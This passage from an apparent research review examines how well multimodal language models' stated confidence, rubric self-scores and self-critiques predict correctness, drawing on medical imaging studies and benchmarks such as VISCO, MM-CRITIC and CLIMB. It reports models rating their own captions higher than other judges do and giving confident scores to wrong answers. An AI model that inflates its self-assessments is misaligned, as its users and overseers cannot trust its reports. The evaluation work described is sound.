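| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.9% | 0.340 | 0.339 | 0.250 | 0.706 | 0.668 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.5% | 0.208 | 0.229 | 0.190 | 0.532 | 0.790 |
| GPT-4o | 43.6% | 0.468 | 0.459 | 0.246 | 0.597 | 0.577 |

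GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were clearly better than chance at giving right answers higher scores than wrong ones. But with only 94 cases, GPT-5's AUROC could be anywhere from 0.61 to 0.83. Some of the result may be luck, because averaging the stated confidence over repeated replies lowered the AUROC to 0.659 for GPT-5 and 0.636 for Claude. The absolute level of the scores was also poor. Every model would have had a better Brier score if it had stated its overall accuracy as its confidence every time.

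Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model, but the confidence it stated with its first answer was nearly useless for finding errors. Its repeated answers varied more on cases it got wrong, and agreement among them had the highest AUROC for either signal, stated confidence or agreement.

The best result for stated confidence comes from dentistry. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models for Four-Class Benchmark* (Abou-Bakr, Saad and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro on 200 cases of four blistering diseases that affect the mouth, 50 of each. For each case, the models received a photograph and the patient's clinical details, and had to choose one of the four diseases and rate their confidence as low (below 50%), moderate (50–79%) or high (80% and above).

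| Confidence | Claude Opus 4.7: cases | Claude Opus 4.7: correct | Gemini 3 Pro: cases | Gemini 3 Pro: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 18 | 22.2% | 0 | – |
| Moderate | 94 | 97.9% | 72 | 72.2% |
| High | 88 | 100% | 128 | 93.8% |

A dentist who rechecked only Claude's 18 low-confidence answers would have found 14 of its 16 mistakes. The counts give an AUROC of 0.96 for Claude and 0.71 for Gemini. But Claude had the worse ECE, 0.251 against 0.083, based on the percentages both models assigned to the four diseases. It was mainly underconfident, since its moderate-confidence answers were almost always right. Underconfidence is much less dangerous than the overconfidence in the other medical studies, and easier to correct.

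The task was unusually controlled, because the right diagnosis was always one of four and the team had excluded unclear photographs and uncertain diagnoses. In 12 of its 16 errors, Claude mistook linear IgA bullous dermatosis for mucous membrane pemphigoid. Its low confidence scores may therefore reflect the known difficulty of telling these two diseases apart more than a general ability to recognise its mistakes. The study also didn't test what confidence Claude would state for patients with none of the four diseases, whom a clinic would also see.

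Recent models did much worse when they had to name a disease without a list of options or a clinical history. In *Diagnostic Performance and Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models*, Arun, Park and colleagues (2026) uploaded 257 X-rays of bone tumours and normal bones to ChatGPT 5.3 and two X-ray apps. ChatGPT's average confidence was 85.4%, but its diagnostic accuracy was 52.6%. One of the apps, based on GPT-4.1, had an average confidence of 91.1% and an accuracy of 36.2%. All three systems were more confident on average when they reported no tumour, although ChatGPT missed about a quarter of the tumours and the GPT-4.1 app missed 30%.

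Wang and Li (2026), in *HalluCXR*, asked models for descriptions, possible diagnoses and yes/no answers about 856 chest X-rays. The ECE of stated confidence was 0.411 for GPT-5.1 and 0.113 for Gemini 3 Flash. These figures partly reflect strict marking, because a long description counted as wrong if it invented or left out a single finding. Errors appeared in 96.5% of GPT-5.1's lists of possible diagnoses, compared with 29.8% of its yes/no answers.

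Gemini's low ECE may also be misleading. Its error rate over all responses was 71.2%, so if the ECE covered all of them, its average confidence could not have been above about 40%, which would be remarkably low. Or the calculation may have left out many long responses. A program extracted the confidence figure from each response, and some responses may have hit the 512-token limit before giving one.

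### Why medicine might differ

Calibration errors in medicine are not clearly larger than elsewhere. The errors of 0.243 and 0.419 in the study by Byun and colleagues, for example, are within the range that Xuan and colleagues found on general image benchmarks. Much of the overconfidence on medical images may arise because the questions are harder but confidence stays the same. Three features of medicine could make the problem worse, however.

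Medical images are unusual, and the decisive detail is often small. In a child's wrist, the normal growth plates can look like fractures. Haupt and colleagues compared boxes drawn by the models with boxes drawn by experts, and at most 0.6% of the fracture images had a box that matched reasonably well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed three quarters of the displaced or complete fractures, which should be the easiest to see. The images did contain the necessary information, since a conventional network could use it. A model that can't tell a broken wrist from a healthy one has little basis for being more confident about one X-ray than another.

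Rare findings are another difficulty. In *HalluCXR*, the models most often invented common findings, such as fluid around the lungs, and most often missed uncommon ones. They missed 75.0% of fractures and 71.2% of collapsed lungs, though the sample had only about 20 cases of each. Wang and Li attribute this to how frequently findings appear in the training data. A model that favours common diagnoses will often be right, so high confidence can look reasonable on average and still be far too high for patients with a rare disease. The difference in accuracy can be large. ChatGPT 5.3 correctly identified 84.6% of osteochondromas, a common benign growth, but did not identify Ewing sarcoma, a rare bone cancer, in any of 29 X-rays.

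Models can also infer the answer from the text. In 47 cases that GPT-4V had diagnosed correctly only after receiving the clinical context, the Aachen radiologists kept the context but replaced the image with a normal one of the same kind. GPT-4V recognised only four of the 47 replacements as normal. Newer models differ in how much they benefit from images. *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination* found that adding the images gave GPT-5.1 no significant benefit, while the Claude models gained modestly and Gemini 3 Pro gained more.

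Relying on the text can be reasonable. Sudden shortness of breath makes a blood clot in the lung more likely, and a doctor would take it into account too. But it is a problem when a doctor who already knows the history wants a second opinion on the scan. If the model's confidence is based mainly on that history, the doctor counts the same evidence twice and may believe that the scan has confirmed the suspected diagnosis.

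## Whether scoring by criteria predicts correctness better than one number

Most tests of self-scores on images ask for a single number. A rubric asks for several, in the hope of revealing weaknesses that one number hides. *Comparing the Efficacy of GPT-4 and Chat-GPT in Mental Health Care*, a text-only study, shows how little a single score can reveal. Both models gave nearly all their own answers 9 out of 10, and their average self-scores differed by only 0.08. The paper's author, a clinical psychologist who marked the answers without knowing which model had produced them, scored GPT-4's 1.77 points higher than ChatGPT's on average. Because there was only one human rater, the gap between the models' higher marks and the psychologist's could partly reflect a strict rater, but correcting for strictness would not distinguish between answers that a model had given the same mark.

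Scoring by criteria might help because it directs the model to properties it can check. If one criterion is whether the picture supports the answer, the model is prompted to look for that support, whereas it can write "9 out of 10" without checking anything. Separate scores also show the user where an answer is weak. Averaging them can break ties, because the average of five scores from 1 to 5 has 21 possible values, while a single score has five.

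There are two main objections. A clear and relevant false answer can get a respectable average, and the marks may move together, in which case the extra ones add little. If five marks vary equally and every pair has the correlation $\rho$, averaging them removes as much random variation as averaging

$$\frac{5}{1+4\rho}$$

unrelated marks. With a correlation of 0.5, the five marks are worth about 1.7 unrelated ones, and with a correlation of 0.93 they are worth 1.06.

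Averaging a model's scores on several criteria can predict correctness better than a single confidence score only if several of those scores are related to correctness and are wrong on different answers. If all the scores fall whenever the model is uncertain, a high clarity score can't raise the average for a wrong answer, but a single score could have conveyed the same uncertainty. Unrelated scores contain more information, but much of it is about style and coverage.

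### Do the marks move together?

Good answers tend to be good in several ways, so some correlation between marks for different criteria is genuine. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) therefore compared GPT-3.5's marks with those human experts gave the same text summaries. GPT-3.5's marks for fluency, coherence, relevance and consistency mostly correlated with each other much more closely than the experts' did. Its marks for one criterion sometimes matched the experts' marks for a different criterion better than their marks for the same one. It may have been mixing up the criteria, since its explanations sometimes commented on other qualities when the prompt asked only about fluency. The researchers then damaged texts in 18 ways, each aimed at one quality, to see whether marks for unrelated qualities fell too. They also found confusion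 between criteria in GPT-4.

In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, another text-only study, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four judge models compare answers to 500 difficult chatbot questions on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then give an overall verdict. They instructed the judges not to mix the criteria, but the rank correlation was still above 0.93 for most pairs. Marking the criteria one at a time changed the numbers considerably but left the ranking of the tested models much the same.

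However, the five marks left 26% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's overall verdicts unexplained, and up to about 90% in DeepSeek-R1-32B's. When a model ends a rubric with its own overall score, that score may therefore be close to a separate judgment. A user who wants a summary of the marks would do better to calculate it with a program.

Letting an overall impression influence the marks for each criterion may be a normal part of grading, not specific to models. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models grade 2,377 student essays and looked for this halo effect. After removing the effects of essay quality and the model's strictness, the analysis measured how strongly the remaining variation in marks was correlated across criteria. A planned comparison suggested that the models had at least as much halo as trained human graders. But when models and humans used the same marking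 scheme, there was no credible evidence that the models had more. Scoring each criterion in a separate call halved the effect.

Whether halo makes a confidence score worse depends on what caused the overall impression. A model that detects a false claim may lower every mark, as the health professionals did with the statement about smoking. If fluent prose raises every mark, including accuracy, the total is more misleading than an accuracy mark unaffected by fluency. The correlation between marks looks the same in both cases, so we can't tell from it whether a rubric predicts correctness.

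The closest evidence on images comes from judge models that grade other models' answers. *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) collected 425 prompts with images, each with two answers. Human annotators chose the better answer on one criterion at a time. For open-ended questions, the criteria were completeness, visual grounding, factuality, expressiveness and clarity. The researchers favoured difficult pairs in which one answer was better on some criteria and worse on others.

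The best judge, o4-mini, agreed with the annotators on every criterion for only 32.8% of the open-ended prompts. Independent errors alone would give a similar figure, because the prompts had 3.3 criteria on average and o4-mini was right on about 70% of individual criteria ($0.70^{3.3} \approx 0.31$). The prompts where people's preferences differed between criteria are more informative. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did best on this measure, chose the same answer on every criterion in a third of these cases. This happened even though the judges saw only one criterion per call, so separate calls do not guarantee separate judgements.

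Some criteria were also much harder for the judges than others. On reasoning problems, GPT-4o agreed with people 84% of the time about which answer was more concise, but only 55% of the time about which had fewer invented or false details. The 55% is consistent with 32 agreements in 58 comparisons, which is close enough to half that GPT-4o may have been guessing. The newer o3 and GPT-5 reached 84% and 83% on false details. For a judge like GPT-4o, a rubric average would combine a fairly reliable score for conciseness with an unreliable one for accuracy.

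*Multi-Crit* can't show whether the marks predict a correct final answer. For the reasoning problems, it kept only pairs in which both final answers were right or both were wrong, to test judgements about other qualities.

### A self-score that decides when to revise

*CLIMB*, from October 2026, comes closer to the question because its model scores its own answers, and the paper compares the scores with accuracy. It is designed for questions that need both a photograph and an encyclopedia, such as which order an animal belongs to. The system finds Wikipedia passages that match the image, keeps five that overlap little, and has the model score them. The model then answers from the best three and scores its answer from 0 to 1 on three criteria:

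- coverage, or whether the passages support the claims in the answer;
- consistency, or whether the answer agrees with the image and the passages;
- specificity, or whether the answer is concrete enough to check.

The confidence score $U$ is their average:

$$U = \frac{\text{coverage} + \text{consistency} + \text{specificity}}{3}$$

If $U$ is below 0.85, the model names up to two missing pieces of information. The system reranks the same five passages to find them, and the model answers again. The new answer replaces the old one only if $U$ rises, and the process stops after at most three rounds.

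On InfoSeek, a set of factual questions about images, accuracy rose with the score, from 32.1% for scores below 0.70 to 34.3% for 0.70 to 0.80, 38.7% for 0.80 to 0.90, and 40.2% for 0.90 or more. Read as probabilities, these scores would be badly wrong, since even the highest group was right only about 40% of the time. According to the paper, $U$ should not be read as a probability.

The ranking is weak too. The paper doesn't give the size of each group, but the overall accuracy of 39.1% limits the possibilities. If group $i$ contains a share $w_i$ of the answers and has accuracy $a_i$, and $\bar{a}$ is the overall accuracy, the AUROC based on the groups is

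$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\sum_{i<j} w_i w_j (a_j - a_i)}{2\,\bar{a}(1-\bar{a})}$$

The most favourable case puts 13.6% of the answers in the lowest group and the rest in the highest:

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{0.136 \times 0.864 \times 0.081}{2 \times 0.391 \times 0.609} \approx 0.52$$

This is barely better than chance. The exact scores could rank answers better than four broad groups do, but probably not by much, because accuracy differs so little between the lowest and highest groups. $U$ would give little help to a user who wanted to find the wrong answers.

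The acceptance rule may make high scores less trustworthy. Suppose the model gives two equally good answers scores that differ only by chance, 0.78 and 0.84. The system keeps the answer with 0.84, so its final scores include more overestimates than its first scores did.

It is also unclear whether the reported results come from an average of criteria. The main text describes the average, and the published prompt includes instructions to give the three marks. But according to the appendix, $U$ in all reported experiments was a single "confidence" field, which the model returned alongside marks for completeness and reliability. If the appendix is right, the accuracy figures are for that single score, not an average.

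The paper also measured accuracy after removing parts of the system. Encyclopedic-VQA is the other set of image questions.

| Version of CLIMB | Encyclopedic-VQA accuracy | InfoSeek accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 34.8% | 39.1% |
| Does not name missing information | 33.7% | 38.7% |
| Does not favour passages with little overlap | 32.4% | 38.1% |
| No critic | 26.9% | 33.4% |
| No repeated rounds | 25.8% | 33.0% |

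Removing the critic lowered performance by 7.9 and 5.7 points, but this doesn't measure the value of the confidence score, because the critic scores both passages and answers. Choosing better passages could explain the whole difference.

The repeated rounds clearly helped, so the revisions the system accepted must have corrected more answers than they spoiled. But a system that always took the latest answer might have done equally well, and so might one that used a single confidence score. Without those two comparisons, we can't tell whether scoring by criteria caused any of the improvement.

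One of the paper's examples shows how all three criteria can miss an error. The model had to name the closest parent taxonomy of a parrot, and the expected answer was a subfamily. It answered "Psittaculidae", the family, which is one level too high, and gave the same answer in the next round after receiving more passages about parrot taxonomy. The confidence score can rise here because the name is specific and consistent with the evidence, and the passages support the claim that the bird belongs to that family. None of the three criteria covers whether this is the closest group. A strict mark for relevance or accuracy might have caught the error.

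### Effort, ability and confidence

*Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison between several self-ratings and one, but all 38 of its tasks were text-only. The researchers removed the picture questions from Humanity's Last Exam before including it. Twelve language models answered questions on subjects including code, mathematics, science and social situations. After each answer, the model rated its effort, understanding and ability from 1 to 10, along with how pleasant the task was and how it affected the model's goals and self-esteem. It gave its confidence last. The researchers used these ratings only as possible signals of failure and took no position on whether a model has anything like self-esteem.

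Effort and ability ratings predicted correctness at least as well as confidence in most settings. *Low* effort ratings were associated with correct answers, so the researchers reversed that scale. On the harder tasks, the AUROC of each model's best single rating exceeded that of confidence by an average of 0.067 for closed models and 0.089 for open ones. These averages somewhat exaggerate the advantage, because the best rating was chosen from seven that included confidence. It could never do worse than confidence, and a lucky result for any of the other six would count as a gain. The consistent success of effort across models is better evidence, because luck would favour different ratings in different models.

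Combining the ratings helped only when a program learned how to weight them. The researchers compared a plain average with two methods that learn from answers already marked right or wrong. The table gives the change in AUROC compared with confidence alone.

| Combination of all seven ratings | Closed models, standard tasks | Open models, standard tasks | Closed models, hard tasks | Open models, hard tasks |
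|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −0.121 | −0.068 | −0.110 | −0.100 |
| Random forest | +0.033 | +0.092 | +0.082 | +0.147 |
| Gradient boosting | +0.053 | +0.107 | +0.107 | +0.169 |

This is the strongest evidence against averaging a rubric without checking its parts. Pleasantness, self-esteem and goals were barely related to correctness, yet the plain average gave them as much weight as effort. In a rubric for image answers, clarity and relevance could dilute the accuracy mark in the same way. The learned combinations show that the extra ratings can still be useful, but someone has to mark a set of answers before the weights can be learned.

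The advantage of scoring by criteria over one number is less clear for the leading closed models. Within individual subject areas, confidence was most often the best predictor for GPT-5.2 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, although effort was most often the best across all twelve models. In one case, a better prompt also made the single number match a criterion rating. On a smaller set of tasks, GPT-5.2 mini's ability rating had an AUROC of 0.89. Its confidence reached 0.88 when the prompt asked for a confidence at each step of the solution, and 0.89 when it asked for four guesses with a confidence for each.

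The seven ratings also overlapped. In most of the larger models, effort, understanding, ability and confidence moved together, while pleasantness, goals and self-esteem formed another group. In the smallest models, all seven moved together. In the four models tested, asking for one rating at a time gave nearly the same numbers as asking for all of them at once. Ratings from the judge models in *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* were less stable.

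Effort ratings usually predicted correctness best on reasoning problems, while confidence and ability ratings did better on factual questions. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that effort is less useful for recall because retrieving a wrong fact need not take more work than retrieving a right one. A similar problem could arise with images. A model that overlooks four of five octopuses may report very little effort, because one octopus is easy to count.

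Asking about effort and ability beforehand also helped some models decide when to abstain. On the hard tasks, Claude was right on 28.2% of questions when it had to answer them all. When it could decline, it was right on 35.2% of those it answered after rating its confidence, and on 41.5% after also rating effort and ability. Declining more questions can produce part of such a gain, but a measure that also penalises needless refusals rose from 0.487 to 0.579, so Claude also got better at choosing when to abstain. For GPT-5.2 mini, the same change raised accuracy only from 45.6% to 45.8%.

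These results support asking a model more than one question about its answer, but they don't specifically support the usual five criteria. Effort and ability concern the model's work on the task, while relevance, completeness and clarity describe the finished text. Effort can predict mistakes well even if it doesn't belong in a rubric for good answers.

### The missing test

No published study seems to have scored the same images and answers with both a single confidence figure and the five criteria. In a fairly simple test, a model would answer about a thousand questions about images, and people would mark the answers. The same model would then see each image, question and answer again in two new conversations. It would give only the chance that the answer is correct in one, and score the answer for accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and evidence support in the other. The answers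 must stay fixed, because otherwise a rubric that prompts the model to write a better answer would look like a better way of scoring.

The comparison would also have to give the model the same opportunity to check the image under both prompts. A rubric that requires a reason for every mark makes the model write much more, and the extra reasoning alone might improve the score. The single-number prompt should therefore require reasons of similar length. Another version could average five single-number scores to test whether the rubric adds anything beyond repetition. Sunkavalli found that repeated grading made essay scores more stable but not as accurate as a second human grader's, so repetition may not help much.

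The test should use the five marks in several forms. Using the accuracy mark alone would show whether thinking about the other criteria improves the model's judgement of truth. Using the plain average would test the method users are most likely to choose. Using a weighted combination, with weights learned from a separate set of marked answers, would show whether the other four marks add anything to accuracy. The test could also compare scoring the whole rubric in one call with scoring each criterion in its own call, as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* does for judge models.

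AUROC would be the fairest main measure. Calibration could be compared next, after fitting both kinds of score to accuracy on the same separate set of answers. With 500 right and 500 wrong answers and an AUROC near 0.65, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the two methods would be about 0.03 to 0.05, depending on how closely their scores agree. A sample of that size would be enough to detect gains as large as those Bhattacharyya and colleagues found on text, but probably not a gain of 0.01 or 0.02. The test should include enough questions on counting, reading charts and naming places to analyse each type separately, since the best criterion may differ between them.

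## Whether a model can find the errors in its own answer

A self-score for accuracy is useful only if the model can find its own mistakes. This is difficult with images, because a model that misread the picture when it answered may misread it the same way when it checks. If GPT-4V counts one octopus in a picture of five, then counts one again when it checks, the check supports its wrong answer.

Suppose a model gets a share $e$ of its answers wrong, its check repeats the mistake in a share $r$ of those cases, and the check wrongly rejects a share $f$ of the right answers. The chance that an answer is wrong even though it passed the check is

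$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{passed}) = \frac{e\,r}{e\,r + (1-e)(1-f)}$$

Suppose a model gets 20% of its answers wrong and, when it checks them, rejects 5% of the right ones. If the check repeats a fifth of the original mistakes, 5% of the answers that pass are wrong. If it repeats nine tenths of them, 19% are wrong, which is barely better than not checking.

Some of this repetition comes from the models' design. In the common design, the vision encoder turns the same picture into the same visual tokens every time, so if it loses a small detail, starting a new conversation can't recover it. Mistakes that happen later, when the language model counts or calculates, are more likely to change on a second attempt. A model that grades another model's answer has an advantage because it may correctly read something the other misread. A model that is good at judging other models' answers may therefore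 still be poor at finding its own errors.

### GPT-4V as a judge of other systems

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4V(ision) as a Generalist Evaluator for Vision-Language Tasks*, compared GPT-4V's scores with human scores on four tasks.

| What GPT-4V scored | Examples | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Original captions of images | 100 | 0.40 |
| The same captions with a false detail | 100 | 0.69 |
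| Images generated from a text prompt | 70 pairs | 0.50 for the better image, 0.60 for the worse |
| Edited images | 30 | 0.43 for following the instruction, 0.39 for realism |
| Customer reviews, compared with the customers' photographs | 50 | 0.83 |

The samples are small, so the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.43 on 30 edited images is wide, from about 0.08 to 0.68. GPT-4V also rated the reviews higher than people did, with an average of 68.9 out of 100 against 60.1.

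The caption test is the closest to self-scoring, since GPT-4V had to compare a text with a picture. The researchers made the false captions by changing a detail such as a colour, a place or a number. When GPT-4V saw the true and false captions together, its choice matched the human verdict 95% of the time. When it scored them separately, agreement fell to 86%. The 86% figure is more relevant here because a model that grades its own answer usually has no alternative to compare it with. But the researchers planted these errors, so the test doesn't show whether GPT-4V would notice an error caused by its own misreading of the picture.

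Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF-V*, took a much less favourable view of GPT-4V as a judge. They found that it consistently misjudged which objects were present and how many there were, though they give no error rate. For their benchmark, they therefore used the text-only GPT-4 as the judge and gave it a description of each image, averaging 706 words. GPT-4V drafted these descriptions, and people corrected and extended them over at least three rounds. A human annotator agreed with 96 of 100 verdicts, compared with 85 of 100 on an older benchmark that gave GPT-4 less information about the images.

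The two findings are compatible, because a judge has little to check in a short caption with one planted error, whereas a long free-form answer may mention a dozen objects. The approach in *RLAIF-V* also avoids the problem, because people have already looked at the picture for the judge.

### Critiques of visual reasoning

A self-critique demands more than a score because the model must say what is wrong. For *VISCO*, Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024) collected 1,645 answers to questions about images, each with a few sentences of reasoning. Annotators marked all 5,604 reasoning steps as correct or incorrect and explained every error. The researchers then had 24 models critique the same answers and combined three measures of how well the models found and explained the errors. GPT-4o scored highest, at 52.4 out of 100. Human experts scored 86.5 on a subset of 265 answers.

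In a second task, the models revised the answers using either their own critique or one written by a person. The measure was the *correction gain*, the share of wrong answers a model corrects minus the share of right answers it makes wrong.

| Model | Gain with human critiques | Gain with the model's own critiques |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.2 | 28.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.7 | 25.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.0 | 24.9 |
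| InternVL2 76B | 72.7 | 11.7 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 31.5 | −2.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 72B | 33.4 | −10.2 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is finding the error, since the better models could usually correct an answer once they had a good critique. This is probably right, but the comparison makes correcting an error look easier than it is, because a human critique such as "there are five octopuses, not one" gives the answer as well as the error.

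A positive correction gain doesn't guarantee higher accuracy either, because right answers usually outnumber wrong ones. In *VISCO*, 30.5% of the answers were wrong. If a model corrected 40% of those and spoiled 20% of the others, its correction gain would be 20 points, but accuracy would change by

$$0.305 \times 0.40 - 0.695 \times 0.20 \approx -0.017$$

The errors that models missed were often errors of perception. GPT-4o's critiques scored 55.7 on reasoning tasks and 46.8 on perception tasks, while the human experts did slightly better on perception (88.5 against 84.6). The researchers also examined 100 failed critiques by hand and found that, even on reasoning tasks, misreading the image contributed to 60% of the failures.

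The models also approved too many answers. LLaVA-1.6 34B marked only 5.7% of the answers as wrong. Such a model, given a rubric that includes an accuracy mark, will give high marks almost regardless of the answer.

*MM-CRITIC* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on 4,471 answers from more than 500 kinds of task. OpenAI's o4-mini correctly judged whether an answer was right 90.0% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 86.5%, GPT-4o 83.0% and the small Gemma 3 4B 54.6%. How good these figures are depends on the mix of right and wrong answers. On the *VISCO* answers, for example, a critic that approved everything would be right 69.5% of the time without finding any errors.

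The models also had to choose the better of two answers. When one was poor and the other good, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly 93.9% of the time and GPT-4o 74.0%. When one was middling and the other good, accuracy fell to 71.6% and 58.9%. This drop is a problem for self-scores because they tend to cluster near the top of the scale, where the model has to separate good answers from slightly flawed ones.

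A long, detailed critique isn't necessarily reliable. GPT-4.1 graded the written critiques in *MM-CRITIC* and tended to give longer ones higher marks. It gave Qwen2.5-VL 32B an average of 8.2 out of 10 and the larger 72B version 6.9, although the two were about equally good at judging whether an answer was right (82.9% and 83.4%). GPT-4o wrote the reference critiques and decided which answers were correct, with access to the official solutions, so any systematic errors it made affect the results.

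In both benchmarks, a fixed group of models wrote the answers. In *VISCO*, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's "own critique" is its critique of another model's answer. These results are therefore better evidence about finding errors in general than about finding one's own, which could be harder for the reasons above.

### A preference for its own answers

A model that scores its own captions higher than other judges do may be biased toward them, or it may score all captions generously. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) describes a test to distinguish these explanations. Twelve multimodal models each wrote a one-sentence caption for each of 4,500 images. Each model then scored all 54,000 captions, once with human-written captions for reference and once without, for a total of 1,296,000 scores.

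The researchers first put all the judges on a common scale, which removes differences in strictness. If $s_{ij}$ is the rescaled average that judge $j$ gives to captions by model $i$, the self-preference of model $i$ is

$$\frac{s_{ii} - \text{mean}_j(s_{ij})}{\text{sd}_j(s_{ij})}$$

This measure compares a model's ratings of its own captions with all twelve judges' ratings of the same captions, so writing better captions doesn't raise the result. A positive value means the model rates its own captions higher than the average judge does.

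All twelve self-preference values were positive, with and without reference captions. Without references, which is closer to self-scoring, GPT-4o had a self-preference of 1.08, Gemini 2.5 Pro 1.84 and InternVL2.5-8B 3.03. The highest possible value with twelve judges is $\sqrt{11} \approx 3.32$. Reference captions roughly halved the bias for GPT-4o but raised it to 2.64 for Gemini, so they don't reliably reduce it. These values measure the bias relative to how much the judges disagree, so a small difference in points can produce a large value if the other judges agree closely.

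Self-preference inflates the scores a model gives its own answers. It also makes those scores worse at ranking the answers if wrong answers get a larger boost than right ones. One example suggests this may happen. Gemini 2.5 Pro mistook some wood for beehives and described a beekeeper who wasn't in the picture, then gave this caption a perfect score of 1.000, compared with its average of 0.761 for its own captions. Most of the other judges scored the caption below their own averages.

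Koyama and colleagues suggest that models favour text they would be likely to write. If so, a misreading that leads a model to write a false caption would also lead it to rate that caption highly. Having the model reason before it judges its answer may not help much. In a text-only comparison, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that two reasoning models also favoured their own responses, and that their bias wasn't necessarily smaller than an ordinary language model's.

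### Systems that act on the critique

Several systems use a critique to revise the answer. *MMCTAgent* (Kumar, Gadhia and colleagues, 2024) does this for questions about images and videos. GPT-4 plans the work and calls tools such as an object detector, a text reader and GPT-4V. GPT-4 also writes criteria for the type of task, such as clarity of reasoning on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-4V then checks the system's answer against these criteria, using the image and the full reasoning, and its feedback can start another attempt.

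| Benchmark | Accuracy without critic | Accuracy with critic |
|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 59.5% | 63.6% |
| MathVista | 53.3% | 56.5% |
| MM-Vet | 70.5% | 74.2% |
| MMBench | 80.2% | 84.2% |
| EgoSchema (video) | 68.8% | 71.2% |
| MMCT-QA (video) | 67.1% | 71.3% |

The critic raised accuracy on all six benchmarks, by between 2.4 and 4.2 points. The last benchmark has only 129 questions, so its gain is five or six more correct answers. A second attempt at every question, without a critic, might also have raised accuracy.

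On MM-Vet, one call to the critic corrected the system's answer on about 15% of all questions and made a right answer wrong on about 9%. These shares imply a larger gain than the table does, so they are best treated as rough. Allowing three calls reduced the share of right answers made wrong to 5%. In some of these cases, the critic asked for more detail and the system invented it.

The critic also accepted some wrong answers. Kumar and colleagues attribute this mainly to using GPT-4V both to read the image and to check the answer, which gave the two roles "shared weaknesses". They suggest using a different model for each role but don't test this. Of these studies, theirs gives the clearest account of a check failing because it repeats the original misreading.

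*ReAgent-V* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2025) uses the same model to answer questions about videos and to criticise the answers. If the critic rejects an answer, it writes smaller questions to locate the error, runs further tools on selected frames, and produces a report with a score. The model then writes three revisions, each with a confidence score. One changes only the final answer, another updates the objects and people involved, and the third can also rewrite the reasoning. If all three confidence scores are above 0.6, the system merges the parts on which the revisions agree. Otherwise, it takes the revision with the highest score.

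Accuracy was higher with this process than without it for all four models on all three benchmarks, but only by 0.1 to 1.4 points, with an average of about 0.5. The largest gain was for LLaVA-Video-7B on EgoSchema, where accuracy rose from 59.4% to 60.8%. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B on VideoMME, it rose from 75.0% to 75.1%. Revisions that could rewrite the reasoning were the least accurate, possibly because the model changed correct steps.

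### Why higher accuracy does not make the score reliable

A critic can improve a system's answers and still leave the user with useless confidence scores. Suppose a system answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. The critic flags 20 of the 40 wrong answers and 5 of the 60 right ones. Used as a two-level score, its verdicts have an AUROC of

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{20}{40} + \frac{55}{60}\right) \approx 0.71$$

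so they help to find mistakes. The system now revises the 25 flagged answers, which corrects ten and spoils two, and accuracy rises from 60% to 68%. If it continues until the critic approves every answer and reports 0.95 for each, its average confidence is 27 points too high and its AUROC is 0.5. The revisions have used up the information in the critic's verdicts. A milder form of this can occur in *CLIMB*, which keeps a revised answer only if its score rises.

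Conversely, a model might recognise that it can't count a dense flock of birds and report low confidence without being able to produce a better count. The score would be useful even though accuracy stayed the same.

The results for *ReAgent-V* can't show whether its confidence scores are calibrated, because the system only needs to rank the revisions and compare their scores with a threshold. Scores of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90 would lead to the same final answer as 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99.

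### When checking is easier than answering

Recognising a right answer is often easier than finding one. A person who struggles to solve an equation can still check a proposed solution by substituting it into the equation. If the same is true of questions about pictures, a model could detect many errors that it couldn't avoid.

Sometimes, though, models do worse at checking than at answering. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, studied models that choose between two answers about an image. In one example, the question asked for the name of a park, which the photograph didn't show. One answer said so, and the other gave an invented name and claimed it was carved on a bench. The model chose the invented name. When the researchers asked it the question directly, it correctly replied that the name couldn't be determined.

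This was part of a wider pattern. Judges were 41 to 59 percentage points less accurate when the more informative answer was the wrong one, and removing the image lowered their overall accuracy by less than five points. If they hardly used the image, misreading it can't explain all their mistakes. To address this, the researchers had the judge first correct the candidate answers against the image, in effect doing part of the answering itself, and then compare the candidates with the corrected version. This improved performance by up to 9.8%.

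Models have difficulty checking their own answers. *Aha Moment Revisited* (2025) tested multimodal models trained with reinforcement learning and found that taking the most common of several answers worked better than having the model verify its answers and pick the best. Giving the model the image during verification didn't necessarily help it judge correctness.

Whether checking an answer is easier than producing it depends partly on the claim. To check "There is a beekeeper", the model only has to answer a yes/no question, which is simpler than describing the whole scene. It can check "There is one octopus" only by counting again. Omissions are harder still to find, because a description that leaves out a person in the background contains no false statement that could direct the model to that part of the picture.

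*RLAIF-V* shows that a model can judge answers better by checking each claim separately than by scoring the whole answer. Yu and colleagues split long answers into single claims, turned each claim into a yes/no question, and had an open-weight model answer the questions from the image. They then ranked the answers by how many claims the model rejected. People agreed with 96.7% of the resulting preferences, compared with 66.7% when the model gave each answer one overall score based on several criteria.

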